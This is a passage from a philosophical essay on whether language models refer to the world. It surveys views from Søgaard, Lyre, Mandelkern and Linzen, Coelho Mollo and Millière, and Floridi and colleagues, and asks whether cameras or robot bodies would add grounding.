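2. The octopus receives only form. As Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Bender and Koller count any observable realisation of language as form, including marks, bytes and movements of the mouth.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it.

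### Søgaard's map

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions and adds his own. He distinguishes *inferential* semantics, the relations between pieces of text (a car is a vehicle), from *referential* semantics, the relation between text and the world. Those he places on the map include the philosopher John Searle, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. The positions differ in how they answer the octopus argument:

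| Position | Defenders | Answer to the octopus argument |
|---|---|---|
| No semantics | Searle; Bender and Koller | They accept its conclusion |
| Inference without reference | Piantadosi and Hill | Some meaning lies in relations between words, which form alone can teach |
| Reference through structure | Lyre | Text mirrors the world closely enough to show what its words are about |
| Reference through chains of speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen | The messages are more than form, because their words have a history of use |
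| Reference for chatbots only | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Human feedback supplies the missing link |
| Reference through structure and chains | Søgaard | Structure settles some words, such as colours, and chains settle others, such as names |

Søgaard suspects that most people who deny language models any semantics would concede, if pressed, that the models can make inferences. A model too small to memorise its training text has to generalise, and such models generalise well on tests of what follows from what. Piantadosi and Hill point out that many meaningful words have no discernible referent. On their view, a camera could add reference for "cup" but would help little with "therefore". Searle thought sensors would change nothing, because a program would receive their signals as more symbols.

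Søgaard's case for reference through structure starts from translation. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by matching the vector spaces of two languages, without any examples of translated words. He argues that this would be impossible if the vectors captured only syntax or inference. But this matches one set of representations to another, not to the world itself, so Søgaard calls the result *weak* reference, meaning reference to the world as something else represents it.

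Another objection, which goes back to Max Newman in 1928, is that structure by itself fits too many things. Søgaard replies that the distances in a model's vector space are fixed and that many of its relations are recognisable ones, such as distance in time. This helps less where the structure is symmetrical, as in Patel and Pavlick's rotated grids. A model's four compass directions can map onto the real ones in eight ways that preserve every distance, since there are four rotations and a mirror image of each. If a camera supplies one labelled example ("this way is north"), two ways remain, and adding an example of east leaves only one. On the structural view, a camera mainly makes reference more precise by settling which of several good matches is correct.

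### Papageno in four versions

*Understanding AI* describes four versions of Lyre's thought experiment about a man named Papageno, who has more contact with the world in each successive version. In the first, he has grown up in a bare room with newspapers, books, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. Lyre considers this essentially a language model's situation. But the telephone makes Papageno more like a chatbot than a model in pretraining, because he can ask what a word means and the person at the other end can correct him.

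The second Papageno also gets pictures and video, which show him details that writers leave out, such as the exact shade of a wall. Lyre doubts that this is as good as perceiving things directly, because any of it could be fake. He compares this Papageno to Hilary Putnam's imaginary brain in a vat, which has never had a body and gets all its experiences from a computer.

The worry about fakes applies just as much to sensors. Someone can feed an old recording into a robot's camera input, and a brain in a vat would receive the same nerve signals that eyes and ears send. The worry therefore applies to looking out of a window as well as to watching television.

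The worry that media can be faked is also mainly about knowledge. If someone shows Papageno a fake picture of a flood in Vienna, he acquires a false belief, and the belief can be false only because his words are already about Vienna and floods. His words might fail to refer only if all his media had been fake from the beginning. Putnam concluded that if a brain had always been in a vat, its word "tree" wouldn't refer to real trees, but at most to something in the simulation.

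The third Papageno perceives the world directly but can't move. Suppose the second one had a live video link to the street outside. It would show what is there now, and nobody would select or edit the picture, so it would give him nearly everything a window would. Direct perception therefore mostly adds independence from other people's choices. A robot's own camera provides this too, although its output is as digital as any television picture.

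Lyre says that the third Papageno is no better off than a patient with complete locked-in syndrome, and so gives the fourth a body that can act. But people who become locked in after an ordinary life still refer to cups, so the comparison doesn't show that reference requires movement. Being able to act lets the fourth Papageno check things, for example by walking round a cup to see whether it is a cardboard cut-out, though a complete simulation would simulate the walk as well.

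David Chalmers goes further than Lyre and argues that a being without any senses could still think. Mathematical thought is perhaps the easiest case to imagine. If Chalmers is right, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself rule out thought, and a camera would only widen the range of things the model could think about. But a being that can think about numbers without senses may still have nothing connecting its word "cup" to cups.

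### Words with a history

Søgaard remarks that if his name were James, it would probably be because someone had given him the name and others had picked it up, not because he fitted the description of a James. This is Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a name refers through a chain of speakers that leads back to the naming. A speaker at the end of the chain can refer to the person while knowing almost nothing about them.

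Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. As Rhee summarises their view, people have already used the strings in a model's training data to refer, and the model's words can refer because they continue that use. Steffen Koch develops the idea for names and certain other basic terms.

On this theory, a camera or a robot arm would not help a model refer to things with names that people already use. Seeing a photograph of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano doesn't make anyone's "Peano" refer to him more than it did before. But no chain of speakers leads to a particular mug that has never come up in any text or conversation. A model with a camera could detect the mug, call it "Mug 7" and pass the name on, which would start a new chain and make the model less dependent on human speakers.

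Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model has this intention. Koch argues that models inherit reference from their training data through a mechanism that sustains it, so the question is whether this mechanism can replace the intention.

Søgaard objects that the chain theory makes reference too easy. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links to human writers as a good one. He also imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the word "slams" and the other on an accidental association with "Benny". They have the same training data, so the chain theory can't explain why the first seems to understand more.

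Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that these examples are about understanding, while their theory is about reference. A child who repeats a minister's name from the radio may refer to the minister without knowing what a minister is. That is a fair answer, but it means we would learn very little about what a model can do with its words by establishing that they refer.

A chain of speakers doesn't explain how a model tells Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. To fill this gap, Rhee proposes that reference works through a *referential profile*, the whole pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections that leads speakers to the same thing. In a language model, training stores many overlapping profiles in the weights, and the context determines which of them shapes the activations. Rhee regards the evidence from studies of model internals as indirect and claims only a derivative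 kind of reference for models. A camera would add a thing's appearance to its profile, which could make reference more precise, for example by distinguishing two people with the same name.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so.

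A state usually carries information about many things, so information alone doesn't determine what the state is about. Suppose that a state in an animal's brain becomes active when a dog is near, but also when a fox is. If the state were about whatever activates it, it would be about dogs-or-foxes and could never be wrong. According to teleological theories, if the state exists because responding to dogs kept the animal's ancestors alive, it is about dogs, and it misrepresents when a fox activates it. These theories explain what a state is about by its function, and a function is usually understood as what something was selected for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

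In a summary for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models can meet both conditions. The models' states carry information about the world because people who live in it wrote the text. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way, although Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on indirect connections is a substantial difference. Selection comes mainly from fine-tuning. If developers reward accurate answers, states survive because they help the model say true things, and whether "Lima is in Peru" is true depends on where Lima is. More tentatively, the two philosophers think that text prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move.

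Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything or has a mind. This partly answers Wojciech Kryszak, who commented under the summary that engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller until its states guide it successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some of those states represent temperature, because on their account representing something doesn't require a mind.

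A harder objection is that training selects for the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a pretrained model's features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. Suppose that human raters judge answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 10. A state that tracks the facts leads to 90 approved answers, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs leads to 100, so training will favour the second. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, also find that text models are not selected for success on tasks in the world.

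This objection is strongest when every reward depends on someone's opinion. Developers also reward models for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and repeating a common mistake about how a function works doesn't help a model pass. But these tests connect a model's states to facts about computers, not to facts about places such as Peru.

The teleological theory faces the same difficulty with animals. The detector a frog uses to catch flies also responds to other small, dark, moving things, and philosophers have long argued about whether it was selected for detecting flies or small, dark, moving things in general. Raters' beliefs about Peru are mostly true, so Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that training selects for tracking Peru by way of the raters. They would then have to accept that training rewards misrepresentation on 10 of the 100 questions in the example.

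Søgaard objects to giving chatbots a special status. If a pretrained model were already so good that fine-tuning changed none of its weights, the chatbot would refer and the original would not, although the two are identical. The same difference would hold between copies of the two files. He finds this absurd. Identical things can differ because of their history, since a perfect forgery of a banknote still isn't money. But a difference in reference between identical models can't explain anything they do. The objection has less force against the 2026 account, which allows that pretraining is sometimes enough.

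On this theory, a camera does not by itself give a model representations of the world. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels unless training selected its states for tracking things in the pictures. A robot arm doesn't help either if the language model just passes commands to a separate controller. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in vision-language-action models, because they think training selects some of these models' states for helping the system act successfully.

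However, most of these models learn by imitation, so training rewards them for matching the human operator, whether or not the cup ends up on the shelf. A robot that practised, and whose weights changed according to where the cup ended up, would be a much clearer case of direct contact with the world. People would still choose the goal, but the reward wouldn't depend on anyone's beliefs about cups.

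### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They describe two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the first, a person consults and interprets written content, and is also connected to the world by experience. On the second, software turns human content into tokens, training on the tokens produces a model, the model outputs a string, and a user interprets it. This second route has no direct link from the world to the model, and the user supplies the meaning. In their view, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but doesn't learn that it is.

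They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if a model's states track things in the world, they do so only by way of people who established the connection. Both sides accept that the connection runs through people, so they disagree about whether borrowed reference is still reference. A historian's reference to Napoleon is also borrowed, but the historian has seen horses, hats and battlefields, or at least things like them, whereas a text-only model has borrowed every word it uses. Anyone who thinks this difference removes reference altogether needs a premise like Harnad's, that borrowing has to end in the borrower's own experience. The theory of chains doesn't contain that premise, and it seems obvious in the dictionary story only because the reader there has no one to learn the language from and no record of how people use it.

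Floridi and colleagues argue that cameras and present-day robots don't give language models direct contact with the world. They count a picture as another representation that people have made, and say that a robot processes digital representations of sensor data instead of experiencing anything. They interpret the experiments in which networks connected words with photographs as linking two sets of representations.

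This part of Floridi and colleagues' argument is less convincing. They define the content a model learns from as written by humans, but a picture that a robot takes while driving down a corridor doesn't fit that definition, since no person composed or chose it. The human eye also converts light into signals, so processing signals can't disqualify the robot. The remaining difference is experience, which Lyre, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, deliberately leaves out of the question of reference. Floridi and colleagues also allow that a system with its own causal link to a limited domain would have a partial solution, and that it is still contentious whether a rich enough connection through sensors and movement could amount to grounding.

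Quigley and Maynard measure grounding for a particular task rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Their example is a kitchen robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". They ask whether each word keeps its meaning, whether the robot finds the right mug, whether it still succeeds in poor light or when the request is paraphrased, and whether it can follow "behind the bowl" in a kitchen it has never seen. They also ask whether the robot itself does the interpreting, and whether success at such tasks shaped its internal states. A text-only model may know more about mugs than the robot does, but it can't tell which mug the speaker means unless someone describes the kitchen to it.
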